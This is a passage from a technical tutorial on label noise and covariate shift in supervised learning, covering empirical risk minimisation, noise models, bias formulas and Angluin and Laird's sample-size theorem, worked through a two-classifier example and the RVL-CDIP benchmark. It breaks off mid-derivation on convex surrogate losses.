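# Models of label noise and distribution shift in supervised learning

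## Training examples, risk and corrupted data

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an email or a scanned page, with a label, the answer somebody has given for it, such as "spam" or "invoice". The training algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces the labels with as few mistakes as possible, and people then apply the rule to unlabelled inputs.

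Training examples can mislead because some labels are wrong (label noise) or because the inputs, even if correctly labelled, are a poor sample of those the rule will later be applied to (distribution shift). Large, widely used data sets have both problems. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting documents by type, holds 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, all from archives that American tobacco companies released through litigation. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a check of every page, which took seven volunteers about two years. They report that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, with 1.5% among resumes and 31.3% among letters. About half of the mislabelled pages fit none of the 16 categories, so no correct label exists for them.

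The narrow source of the pages matters too. Seven image-only models got 89 to 93% of the benchmark's own test pages right, but only 61 to 71% of 1,002 pages from other sources. Label errors explain part of this drop, because the same models reached 73 to 87% on the outside pages after Larson and Leach retrained them on corrected labels. Label noise and distribution shift occur together in real data, but the theory treats them separately.

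### Classifiers, loss and risk

A classifier h is a rule that gives one label to every input x. When there are two classes, learning theorists usually write the labels as +1 and −1. The simplest way to score a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when h(x) differs from the correct label and 0 when the two agree. The risk of h is its expected loss,

R(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y).

Here X is a random input from the target distribution, the population on which the classifier will be judged, and Y is the correct, or clean, label of X. A risk of 0.11 means 11 mistakes per 100 inputs on average.

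Often the input does not determine the label. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then any guess about such a person is wrong at least 40% of the time. The clean class probability η(x) = P(Y = +1 | X = x) describes this uncertainty. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 wherever η(x) is at least one half, and −1 elsewhere. It picks the more probable label at every input, so no classifier has a lower risk. Its chance of a mistake at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is zero only where the label is certain.

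### The running example

Suppose that the inputs fall into two clusters. Cluster A makes up 80% of the target population and cluster B the other 20%. The two classes are equally common, and every input has one correct label, so that η(x) is always 0 or 1. Two classifiers are on offer. The first, h1, errs on 5% of A and 35% of B, and the second, h2, errs on 15% of A and 5% of B. Their risks are

R(h1) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11,

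R(h2) = 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13.

So h1 is the better classifier, although it does badly on the smaller cluster. Most of its mistakes are false negatives (inputs of class +1 classified as −1), while most of h2's are false positives (inputs of class −1 classified as +1).

| Share of the target population | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in cluster A | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Errors in cluster B | 0.07 | 0.01 |
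| False negatives | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| False positives | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| All errors (the risk) | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Each class is half of the population, so h1 misclassifies 18% of the positive inputs and 4% of the negative ones, while h2 misclassifies 4% of the positive inputs and 22% of the negative ones.

Finally, the two classifiers are never wrong on the same input. Both are right on 76% of the population, only h1 is right on 13%, and only h2 is right on 11%. The comparison depends entirely on the 24% where they differ, so corrupting the training data can reverse it by favouring h2 on a fairly small part of the population. For each kind of corruption, the question is which classifier a training algorithm prefers once the data are corrupted.

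### Empirical risk minimisation

In practice, R(h) is impossible to compute because it is an average over an unknown distribution. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes the usual alternative, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM chooses the classifier h with the lowest empirical risk R̂(h), which is the share of the n training examples on which h disagrees with the label. Many older methods, including least squares, are special cases of ERM.

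With clean examples from the target distribution, R̂(h) equals the target risk on average, but it can be too high or too low on any one sample. In the running example, ERM chooses between h1 and h2. On 100 clean examples, h2 makes fewer mistakes than h1 about 30% of the time, and ERM then picks h2, the worse classifier. This happens about 9% of the time with 1,000 examples and about 0.002% of the time with 10,000.

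Real training algorithms choose among vastly more than two candidates, and the more candidates there are, the likelier it is that a poor one looks good by accident. Vapnik therefore asks for uniform convergence, which means that the gap between empirical risk and risk closes for every classifier in the class at once. He bounds the gap by means of the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

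R(h) < R̂(h) + √[ (d (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / n ].

For linear rules on ten features, d is 11. With δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.10 for 10,000 examples and about 0.012 for a million. This worst-case guarantee is much looser than the calculation for h1 and h2, but it covers infinitely many classifiers and holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

### Rich and restricted classes

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split the excess of a trained classifier's risk over the Bayes risk into two parts. The estimation error is the difference in risk between the trained classifier and the best one in its class, and it comes from having a finite sample. The approximation error is the difference in risk between the best classifier in the class, which may still be poor, and the Bayes classifier. A larger sample does not reduce the approximation error.

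A class is rich if it contains the Bayes classifier, so that its approximation error is zero, and restricted if it does not. The pair {h1, h2} is restricted, because every input in the example has one correct label, so the Bayes classifier makes no mistakes, while h1 and h2 both do. A classifier from a rich class can predict the more probable label at each input separately, so a corruption does lasting harm only if it changes which label is more probable at some input. With a restricted class, ERM has to weigh mistakes on some inputs against mistakes on others. A corruption can then do lasting harm by changing the weights, even if the more probable label stays the same at every input.

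Modern neural networks are close to the rich end of the range of hypothesis classes. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) studies image classifiers that had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels in their training data. A class that can fit nearly every wrong label is large enough to contain very good classifiers too, but the fit alone does not prove that the class contains the Bayes classifier or ensure that training finds it.

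Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show the danger of a rich class with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the label is +1 with probability η(x) = 0.9 at every input. The Bayes classifier always answers +1 and has risk 0.1. The nearest-neighbour rule makes no mistakes on its training data, so it minimises empirical risk over the class of all classifiers, yet its risk is about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for any sample size. Richness therefore helps only when something else, such as a finite VC dimension, limits the estimation error.

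### One distribution, or two

All of these guarantees depend on the training examples coming from the target distribution. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) calls this a typical assumption of machine learning that is usually crucial for rigorous results. Corruption breaks the assumption, because the distribution that produced the training examples then differs from the one used to evaluate the classifier.

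To see how they can differ, it helps to split the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

Vapnik assigns a separate mechanism to each factor. A "generator" produces inputs according to P(X), and a "supervisor" labels each input according to P(Y | X). Label noise corresponds to a faulty supervisor. The inputs still follow P(X), but the training data contain an observed label Ỹ that may differ from Y, so the second factor is no longer P(Y | X). Covariate shift corresponds to a different generator, which changes the proportions of the inputs but leaves P(Y | X) the same. In the running example, label noise would flip some of the labels within A and B, and covariate shift would alter the 80:20 split between them.

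Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, sort more than a dozen published models of corruption largely by which factor changes. Several of these models differ only in what a label flip may depend on: nothing, the true class, or the particular input. Others fit the scheme less neatly. Target shift, for example, changes how common each class is but not the distribution of inputs within each class, and in general this alters both P(X) and P(Y | X). The two factors can also change independently, as in a case analysed in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018).

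Label noise makes it necessary to distinguish two risks. The clean risk R(h) is the probability that h(X) differs from the clean label Y, and is the quantity people care about. The noisy risk R̃(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Ỹ) is the probability that h(X) differs from the observed label, and can be estimated from the training data. Diochnos reserves the word "risk" for the clean risk and calls the noisy risk a disagreement rate, a useful reminder that a classifier can disagree with an example because its label is wrong.

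The reason labels vary matters when the target labels are clean. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf remark that a learner need not care whether labels vary because annotators make mistakes or because the classes overlap, since η(x) covers both. This holds when the same labels are used for training and judging. In the nearest-neighbour example, one label in ten is −1, and the training data look the same whichever cause is responsible. If the classes overlap, no classifier can have a risk below 0.1. If the correct label is always +1 and the −1s are mistakes, the classifier that always answers +1 has a clean risk of zero.

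### Bias and variance

The empirical risk R̂(h) can differ from the clean risk on the target distribution because of variance and bias. Variance is the scatter of R̂(h) from sample to sample, and it shrinks as n grows. It is why ERM picks h2 in 30% of samples of 100. Bias is the gap between the average value of R̂(h) over all possible training samples and the clean risk on the target distribution. For any fixed classifier, it is zero when the examples are clean and come from the target distribution. With corrupted examples it is generally not zero, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

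Suppose that some corruption raises the expected training error of h1 from 0.11 to 0.15 and that of h2 from 0.13 to 0.14. With a small sample, ERM may still choose h1 by luck, but with a very large one it chooses h2 almost every time. This happens because the corruption adds 0.04 to the error of h1 but only 0.01 to that of h2. If it had added 0.04 to both, the error estimates would still be biased, but ERM would almost always choose h1 with a very large sample.

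(Statisticians also use "bias" for the approximation error. That is a fault of the class, and it is there even when every example is clean.)

Survey research offers a well-measured case because a survey percentage, like an empirical risk, is an average of ones and zeros over a sample. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first Covid-19 dose. One, a survey of Facebook users, drew about 250,000 responses a week. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, yet by May 2021 the survey was 17 points too high. Bradley and colleagues estimated that in April it was as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Another survey, a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people, was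 4.2 points off in mid-May, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Their formula shows how little it takes:

error = (correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated) × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where N is the population, n the sample and σ the standard deviation of the answers. With about 255 million American adults and a sample of 250,000, the square root is about 32 and σ about 0.5. A correlation of roughly 0.01 is then enough for an error of 17 points.

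*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem with the same split for noisy labels. It considers problems in which the noisy labels may carry little or no signal about the correct class on a share ε of the inputs. For any learning method, there is some such problem with two classes on which the method's risk exceeds the Bayes risk by at least ε/2 plus a term proportional to 1/√n. More data shrinks only the second term.

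Corrupted test labels also bias the scores of finished models. On the 40,000 original test pages of RVL-CDIP, the neural document model LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% and a simple linear classifier on text and image features scored 93.1%. This 1.7-point lead was much larger than the sampling error of about 0.1 points per score. After Larson and Leach corrected 1,166 test labels and removed 3,553 pages that had no single settled label, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.6% and the linear classifier 94.8%, without any retraining. Much of LayoutLMv3's lead had come from agreeing with faulty labels. On the 1,166 corrected pages, it gave the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time, because its training data contained the same kinds of mistake.

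## What the corruption may depend on, and the bias it causes

The harm from wrong labels depends on which examples have them as well as how many do. Theorists therefore classify label noise by what the chance of a wrong label may depend on.

### Models of label noise and covariate shift

Let F be 1 if the observed label of an example is wrong (Ỹ ≠ Y) and 0 if it is right. The flip rate

ρ(x, y) = P(F = 1 | X = x, Y = y)

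is the chance of a wrong label on an example with input x and clean label y. With two classes this function describes the chance of every error, since a wrong label can only be the other one. (Many papers, including that of Diochnos, write η for the flip rate. Here η(x) is always the clean class probability.)

Each standard model is an assumption of conditional independence. For example, F is independent of X given Y if, within each class, knowing the input does not help predict which labels are wrong.

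Independent noise assumes that F is independent of X and Y together, so the flip rate ρ(x, y) is a single number. A clerk who presses the wrong key for 3% of documents, regardless of their content or class, produces this kind of noise. Class-conditional noise assumes that F is independent of X given Y, so each class has its own flip rate. If people often leave spam in their inbox but rarely mark a genuine message as spam, the flip rate is high for spam and low for genuine messages. The model also assumes that every spam message is equally likely to be left in the inbox.

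Under cluster-dependent noise, F is independent of X and Y given the cluster g(X) that contains the input, for example when a careful team labels one archive and a careless team labels another. Under instance-dependent noise, F is independent of Y given X, and the rate ρ(x) can differ at every input. A blurred page can then be more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one, regardless of class. The most general model, which Iacovissi and colleagues call instance- and label-dependent noise, makes no independence assumption.

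Under covariate shift every label is correct, so F is always 0, and the assumption concerns a variable S that is 1 for examples in the training data and 0 for examples from the target population. Covariate shift means that Y is independent of S given X, so P(Y | X) is the same in the training data and the target population, while P(X) may differ. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its own patients, who are older than the people the model will serve. This is covariate shift if the patients are as likely to have the disease as anyone else with the same age and symptoms. If, among people with the same age and symptoms, those with the disease are more likely to come to the hospital, then S depends on Y given X and the assumption fails. Iacovissi and colleagues warn that some authors use "covariate shift" and "sample selection bias" interchangeably, although selection can also depend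 on the label.

| Model | Flip rate | Independence assumption | Models it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | ρ | F independent of (X, Y) | none |
| Class-conditional noise | ρ(y) | F independent of X given Y | independent |
| Cluster-dependent noise | ρ(g(x)) | F independent of (X, Y) given g(X) | independent |
| Instance-dependent noise | ρ(x) | F independent of Y given X | independent, cluster-dependent |
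| Instance- and label-dependent noise | ρ(x, y) | none | all four above |
| Covariate shift | 0 | Y independent of S given X | none of the above |

Class-conditional noise is not always a case of instance-dependent noise. Where the classes overlap, the same input can belong to either class, and its label may flip at a different rate for each. In the running example, every input has one correct label, so ρ(x, y) reduces to a function of x, and all the label-noise models in the table are cases of instance-dependent noise.

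The containments also depend on how the clusters are drawn and how the rates are limited. Diochnos describes a model called constant-partition noise, which divides the pairs (x, y), rather than the inputs alone, into a fixed number of regions with one rate each. If the regions are the two classes, the result is class-conditional noise. But theorems about constant-partition noise usually require every rate to be below one half, while those about class-conditional noise only require the two rates to add up to less than 1. Rates of 0.6 and 0.2 meet only the second requirement. Rates above one half are plausible for pseudo-labels, which Diochnos mentions. A previously trained model assigns these to unlabelled data, and they may be wrong more than half the time on some parts of the inputs.

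### Two meanings of "not at random"

Applied papers often use three coarser groups, which Frénay and Verleysen (2015) proposed in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, modelling them on the statistics of missing data. Frénay and Kabán (2014) summarise them in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*. Labels are "noisy completely at random" (NCAR) if errors are independent of both the true class and the input. They are "noisy at random" (NAR) if the chance of an error depends only on the true class. If it also depends on the input, for example because labellers make more mistakes near the boundary between two classes, the labels are "noisy not at random" (NNAR). Cluster-dependent and instance-dependent noise are both NNAR.

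In November 2026 Diochnos used the same three abbreviations but changed the meaning of two. NCAR is still independent noise. NAR now covers any random mechanism whose rate depends on the class, the input or both. He reserves NNAR for adversaries, who choose the corruption and may know the learning algorithm. Diochnos notes that this differs from Frénay and Verleysen's usage and that no three-way division is universally accepted.

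The disagreement matters when someone reports that a method withstands NAR noise, because the claim covers only class-conditional flips under Frénay and Verleysen's definitions but also covers instance-dependent flips under Diochnos's. Both distinctions have merit. Frénay and Verleysen separate noise that a few numbers can describe from noise that requires a function of x, which matters to anyone estimating the noise rates. Diochnos separates noise that arises by chance from noise introduced on purpose.

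Neither scheme closely follows the one it is modelled on in missing-data statistics. There, data are "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends on recorded values but not on the missing ones. With noisy labels, the input is recorded and the clean label is hidden. A strict analogy would therefore put noise that depends only on the input under "at random" and class-conditional noise under "not at random", which is nearly the reverse of Frénay and Verleysen's usage. Stating what ρ depends on is safer than relying on these terms.

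### Corruption as a Markov kernel

Iacovissi and colleagues try to replace the collection of names with one mathematical object, the Markov kernel. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) defines a Markov kernel as a function that assigns to each starting value a probability distribution over results. An ordinary function is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on one result. When there are finitely many values, a kernel is a table with one column for each starting value, and each column adds up to 1. The transition matrix T of class-conditional noise is a kernel that turns clean labels into observed ones.

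Iacovissi and colleagues illustrate the idea with crime data, using invented rates. The clean label is whether a person offended again, and the observed label is whether the police arrested that person again. Half of the black people and half of the white people reoffend. The police miss 10% of black reoffenders and 20% of white ones, and never arrest anybody who did not reoffend. The kernel takes a pair (group, clean label) and returns a pair (group, observed label). Each of the four possible pairs starts with a share of 10/40. After the corruption, the shares are 9/40 and 11/40 for black people with and without a new arrest, and 8/40 and 12/40 for white people. The observed reoffending rate is therefore 45% for black people and 40% for white people, although the true rates are equal. The flip rate depends on both the group and the class, so this is instance- and label-dependent noise.

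Their typology sorts kernels by what the corruption depends on and what it changes, each of which can be the input, the label or both. A measurement error that depends only on the true input is a kernel from inputs to inputs, and class-conditional noise is a kernel from labels to labels. Combining one kernel for the input with one for the label gives seven types of joint corruption. These seven types, together with kernels that do not split in this way, cover every possible change from one distribution of examples to another.

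That completeness is a weak guarantee, because a kernel exists between any two distributions. One such kernel discards the clean example and draws a new one from the corrupted distribution. Many different kernels usually produce the same corrupted distribution, so finding one that fits does not reveal what happened to the examples. Iacovissi and colleagues write instance-dependent noise as a kernel from inputs to labels. Taken literally, this kernel would draw the observed label without using the clean one, so the input in their notation has to be read as what the flip rate depends on. They also stress that they order corruptions by structure, so a kernel that depends on more variables is more complex but does not necessarily do more damage.

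The more useful result concerns the learning problem that corruption leaves behind. Suppose that a label flips at rate ρ(x, y). With a loss ℓ, the expected loss of h on the example is

(1 − ρ(x, y)) ℓ(h(x), y) + ρ(x, y) ℓ(h(x), −y).

This is also a loss for the prediction h(x), so training on noisy labels is equivalent to training the same classifiers on clean data with a different loss.

Corrupting the inputs changes the model class as well as the loss. If a kernel turns x into a random x̃, the expected loss averages ℓ(h(x̃), y) over the possible values of x̃, so it depends on the predictions of h at many points. Suppose a rule diagnoses fever above 38.0 °C and the thermometer's error is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and +0.5 °C. A patient whose true temperature is 38.2 °C then gets the diagnosis with probability 0.7. As a function of true temperature, the sharp rule has become a blurred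 one, so learning from such readings amounts to choosing among blurred classifiers.

This difference determines how far loss correction works. Loss correction replaces the training loss with one chosen so that the best classifier on corrupted data is also the best on clean data under the original loss. Iacovissi and colleagues extend the method from class-conditional noise to flip rates that depend on both x and y. The classical guarantee is lost for corrupted inputs, and they called this a negative result in an earlier version of their paper. In the version published in 2026, they give correction formulas for corrupted inputs too, under a relaxed requirement that the corrected problem reproduce the best achievable losses but not necessarily the classifier that achieves them on clean data. All of these results assume that the kernel is known and do not account for finite-sample errors.

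Covariate shift also changes the inputs, but it does not blur the relation between inputs and labels, because every training input keeps its own label. We can describe the change without a kernel, since it only makes some inputs too common in the training data and others too rare. Multiplying each loss by the importance weight w(x) corrects for this, provided that every input in the target population can also occur in the training data.

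Diochnos presents a classic argument by Kearns and Li about how much harm corrupted inputs can do. Suppose two candidate classifiers differ only on one input v, which makes up a share ε of the population. An adversary may replace both the input and the label in a random share ρ of the examples, and always replaces them with v and the wrong label. The learner sees v with the right label in a share (1 − ρ)ε of the examples and with the wrong label in a share ρ. These shares are equal when ρ = ε/(1 + ε), and then no algorithm can tell which classifier is correct, however many examples it has. For ε = 0.05, the adversary needs to corrupt only 4.8% of the examples. An adversary who may change only the labels of a random share of examples cannot hide the correct classifier at any rate below one half, since most examples of v keep the correct label.

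### The bias under label noise

The flip rate alone is not enough to predict what ERM will do. That requires the noisy risk R̃(h), which the training error estimates. For a fixed classifier h, let e be 1 when h(X) ≠ Y and 0 otherwise, so that R(h) = E[e].

With two classes, h disagrees with the observed label in exactly two cases: h is wrong and the label is right, or h is right and the label is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree. The 0-1 loss against the observed label is therefore

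e(1 − F) + (1 − e)F = e + F − 2eF.

Now average over the flips for a given x and y. The value of e does not change, because h and the clean label stay the same, while F averages to ρ(x, y). The expected loss on the example is e + ρ − 2ρe. Averaging over all examples gives

R̃(h) = R(h) + E[ρ] − 2E[ρe].

By the definition of covariance, E[ρe] = E[ρ]R(h) + Cov(ρ, e). Putting this in gives

R̃(h) = E[ρ] + (1 − 2E[ρ])R(h) − 2Cov(ρ, e).

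The term E[ρ], the overall share of wrong labels, is the same for every classifier. The factor 1 − 2E[ρ] shrinks all differences in risk by the same proportion and keeps their order as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Only the covariance depends on where h makes its mistakes. If labels flip more often where h is wrong, the covariance is positive and lowers the noisy risk, because a wrong prediction counts as correct when it matches a wrong label. If ρ is constant, the covariance is zero, and the formula reduces to the one Diochnos derives for independent noise from the same two cases.

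If 2.6% of the labels in the running example are wrong, comparing several places where the errors might fall shows how much the covariance can matter.

| Where the 2.6% of wrong labels fall | R̃(h1) | R̃(h2) | ERM with a very large sample picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 0.110 | 0.130 | h1 |
| Evenly over all inputs | 0.130 | 0.149 | h1 |
| Only where both classifiers are right | 0.136 | 0.156 | h1 |
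| Only where h1 is wrong | 0.084 | 0.156 | h1 |
| Only where h2 is wrong | 0.136 | 0.104 | h2 |

In the last row, every flipped label adds an error to h1 and removes one from h2. The clean gap between them is 2 percentage points, so flipping just over 1% of all labels is enough to reverse their order if all the flips fall where only h1 is right. If the flips instead fall only where both classifiers are right, both get the same number of extra errors and the gap stays at 2 points, even though the flip rate is uneven.

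Diochnos gives an attack with the same arithmetic. He separates noise, where chance decides which examples an adversary may corrupt, from poisoning, where the adversary picks the examples. In his example, a poisoner flips just over half of the labels in a region that makes up slightly more than ε of the population. This changes slightly more than a share ε/2 of all labels, and it can force ERM to choose a classifier with a clean risk of at least ε, although the class contains a perfect one.

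An adversary can also mislead the learner when chance decides which labels it can change. Under what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, the adversary gets to choose each example's label with probability ρ. He proves that ERM can succeed at any ρ below one half if the class contains a perfect classifier, but the pair {h1, h2} does not contain one. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and the adversary flips every label it can on the 13% of inputs where h2 is wrong, and no others. This flips 1.3% of the labels, which raises R̃(h1) to 0.123 and lowers R̃(h2) to 0.117.

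The factor of 2 in the formula comes from having two classes, where a wrong prediction always matches a wrong label. With more classes, the two match only with some probability q, which can vary by example, and the last term, −2E[ρe], becomes −E[ρe] − E[ρqe]. If wrong labels are spread evenly over 15 wrong classes, q is 1/15 and few mistakes are scored as correct. On the pages whose test labels Larson and Leach corrected, LayoutLMv3 had predicted the old wrong label about three times in four, so a great many of its mistakes had been scored as correct.

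### The bias under covariate shift

For covariate shift, the calculation starts from the importance weight, w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x), where the two p's are the probabilities (or densities) of the input x. Since P(Y | X) is the same in both distributions, w(x) is also the ratio for the whole pair (x, y). Weighting the training examples by w therefore gives averages over the target distribution:

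R_target(h) = E_train[w e].

If every input in the target distribution can occur in training, the weights average to 1 over the training distribution, because they turn one probability distribution into another. The definition of covariance then gives E_train[w e] = 1 × R_train(h) + Cov_train(w, e), and so

R_train(h) = R_target(h) − Cov_train(w, e).

The training error is too high on average if the training data contain too many of the inputs on which h errs, because w is low on those inputs and its covariance with e is negative. If such inputs are twice as common in training as in the target population, w is 1/2 wherever h is wrong, and a classifier with a target risk of 0.11 has a training risk of 0.22. The covariance is −0.11, which equals the target risk minus the training risk. Bradley and colleagues' formula for survey errors has the same structure, with the correlation between answering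 the survey and being vaccinated in place of the covariance between w and e.

Both biases amount to counting mistakes unequally. The result for label noise is the same as

R̃(h) = E[ρ] + E[(1 − 2ρ)e],

so a mistake on an example with flip rate ρ counts 1 − 2ρ times. A mistake counts fully where labels are always right and not at all where they are wrong half the time, and at higher flip rates the noise rewards it. Under covariate shift, if the same inputs can occur in both distributions, a mistake at x counts 1/w(x) times in training. If the count is the same positive number for all examples, ERM ranks classifiers by noisy or training risk exactly as it would by clean target risk. (For covariate shift that number can only be 1, since the weights average to 1, and there is then no shift.) The order can change only if the count varies together with the classifiers' errors, and does so differently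 for the classifiers in the comparison.

### When errors depend on each other

Neither formula requires the errors on different examples to be independent. The empirical risk is an average over n examples, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the examples are dependent. Suppose a clerk labels 1,000 examples in ten batches of 100 and, for each batch, has a 0.1 probability of misreading the instructions and flipping every label. Each label then has a 0.1 probability of being flipped, so the expected training error of h is the same as if the labels had flipped independently at that rate.

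Dependence increases the variance instead. When labels flip independently, the share of wrong labels in a sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points around its mean of 10%. When they flip in whole batches, it is about 9.5 points, as if there were ten examples instead of a thousand. Bounds like Vapnik's assume independent examples, so they do not apply directly here. Malicious noise has the same problem, because the adversary's choices may depend on earlier examples. Diochnos therefore treats the training sample in that model as a single object instead of a series of independent draws.

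The formulas require that h not depend on the training labels, but a trained classifier does, because the labels helped to select it. If every flip rate is below one half, any classifier's noisy risk, which is its expected error against fresh labels from the same source, is at least E[ρ]. A neural network that has memorised its training data can still have zero training error, because it can agree with all of the observed labels, including the wrong ones.

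## Independent noise, with one flip rate for every example

Independent noise is the simplest model of wrong labels and has the most reassuring theorems. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced it to learning theory as the "Classification Noise Process". A reliable source draws an input from the target distribution. Independently for each example, the learner then receives the correct label with probability 1 − ρ and the opposite label with probability ρ, where ρ is the same for every input and below one half.

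Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from searches of travellers. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, or an innocent traveller is blamed for contraband that someone else hid in their luggage. If half of the reports were wrong, they would carry no information about who is a smuggler. The model suits cases where a reliable process supplies the inputs and a separate, fallible process labels them. It does not cover cases where the inputs are corrupted too, as on a faulty transmission line.

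### The ranking survives, at a price

With a constant flip rate, the covariance between ρ and the classifier's errors is zero, so the noisy risk is

R̃(h) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) R(h).

A classifier with a lower clean risk therefore always has a lower noisy risk. Diochnos points out that this holds even if no classifier in the class is perfect, as with h1 and h2.

| Flip rate ρ | R̃(h1) | R̃(h2) | Gap | 1/(1 − 2ρ)² | Chance that ERM picks h2 with 10,000 examples |
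|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 10% | 0.188 | 0.204 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0.266 | 0.278 | 0.012 | 2.8 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 0.344 | 0.352 | 0.008 | 6.3 | 5% |
| 40% | 0.422 | 0.426 | 0.004 | 25 | 20% |

At every rate, h1 still performs better on average. But the gap shrinks while the variation between samples stays about the same, so ERM needs more examples to select h1 reliably.

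Angluin and Laird's main theorem puts a number on this. Take a class of N classifiers, one of which is perfect, and suppose the learner knows an upper bound ρ_b on the flip rate, with ρ ≤ ρ_b < 1/2. If the number of examples satisfies

n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε² (1 − 2ρ_b)²],

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier with the fewest disagreements in the sample has a clean risk below ε.

The proof compares two noisy risks. The perfect classifier disagrees with a share ρ of the observed labels, and any classifier with clean risk ε or more disagrees with at least ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ). If every classifier's training error differs from its noisy risk by at most half the gap between these two values, no classifier with clean risk ε or more can have a lower training error than the perfect one. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, gives the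 number of examples this takes, which grows with the inverse square of the gap. Noise narrows the gap by the factor 1 − 2ρ, so it multiplies the sample size by 1/(1 − 2ρ)². This multiplier is 2.8 at 20% noise, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%.

In the customs example, Angluin and Laird suppose that the official will accept an error rate of 20% and wants to be 98% sure of achieving it. With 1,000 candidate rules, the theorem calls for about 1,600 searches if at most 20% of the reports are wrong, and about 14,400 if up to 40% are. A million candidate rules would raise the first figure only to about 2,560, because the bound grows with the logarithm of N, the number of rules. With reliable reports, 55 searches are enough, since the official can discard every rule that makes a single mistake. The increase from 55 to 1,600 is much larger than the factor of 2.8 that the formula attributes to noise, because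 the formula is loose when there is little noise (it gives 576 searches for ρ_b = 0). Laird had already derived a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The learner does not need to know ρ_b in advance. On average, a perfect classifier disagrees with a share ρ of the labels and no other classifier disagrees with fewer, so the lowest training error in the class estimates the flip rate. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 as ρ_b, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops when the lowest training error is safely below the value tried. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the lowest training error overstates the noise, and for h1 and h2 at 20% noise it would be about 0.266.

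The theorem does not account for computing time. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple rules, which answer "yes" when every feature on some list is present. A fast method for this task would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. For some classes of rules, a different procedure avoids this search. For example, Angluin and Laird give a procedure for rules made of many short conditions that tests each condition separately.

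### Where the wrong labels go when there are many classes

With k classes, a wrong label can be any of k − 1 others. Suppose that each input has one correct label, that it flips with probability ρ, and that the errors spread evenly over s of the wrong classes. The correct label then appears with probability 1 − ρ and each of the s wrong ones with probability ρ/s. The correct label is the most common one as long as 1 − ρ > ρ/s, which means

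ρ < s/(s + 1).

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) call this threshold the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. With ten classes and uniform flips, s is 9 and the threshold is 90%. Even at 80% noise, the correct label appears 20% of the time and each wrong one only 8.9%. With 1,000 classes the threshold is 99.9%. If all the errors in a class go to a single other class, s is 1 and the threshold is 50%, however many classes there are. The flip rate is then still the same for every example, but the wrong label depends on the class.

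Oyen and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes and 100 training examples per class. Accuracy against clean labels held up until the noise came near the predicted threshold and then fell steeply.

They state the threshold for overlapping classes too, but for such classes it holds in general only when flips are uniform. Uniform flips give class i the observed probability ρ/(k − 1) + (1 − kρ/(k − 1)) P(Y = i | x), which keeps the classes in order up to the threshold. If each class's errors all go to one other class, the order can change at a much lower flip rate. Suppose an input has clean probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three classes, and class 1 flips to class 2, class 2 to class 3 and class 3 to class 1. Class 1 then has the observed probability 0.5 − 0.4ρ and class 2 has 0.4 + 0.1ρ, which are equal at ρ = 20%, well below 50%.

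### Convex losses and Long and Servedio's counterexample

All of these results concern the 0-1 loss, but practical training algorithms minimise a smooth surrogate loss instead. The number of mistakes changes in jumps, so its slope does not show which way to adjust the classifier, and Angluin and Laird's hardness result rules out a fast general search. With a surrogate loss, the classifier computes a score f(x), whose sign is the prediction, and the loss depends on z = y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is both right and confident. A common choice is the logistic loss, φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)). It is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. With a linear score, the total loss is then convex too, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

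When labels flip at rate ρ, the expected loss on an example is (1 − ρ)φ(z) + ρφ(−z), which equals

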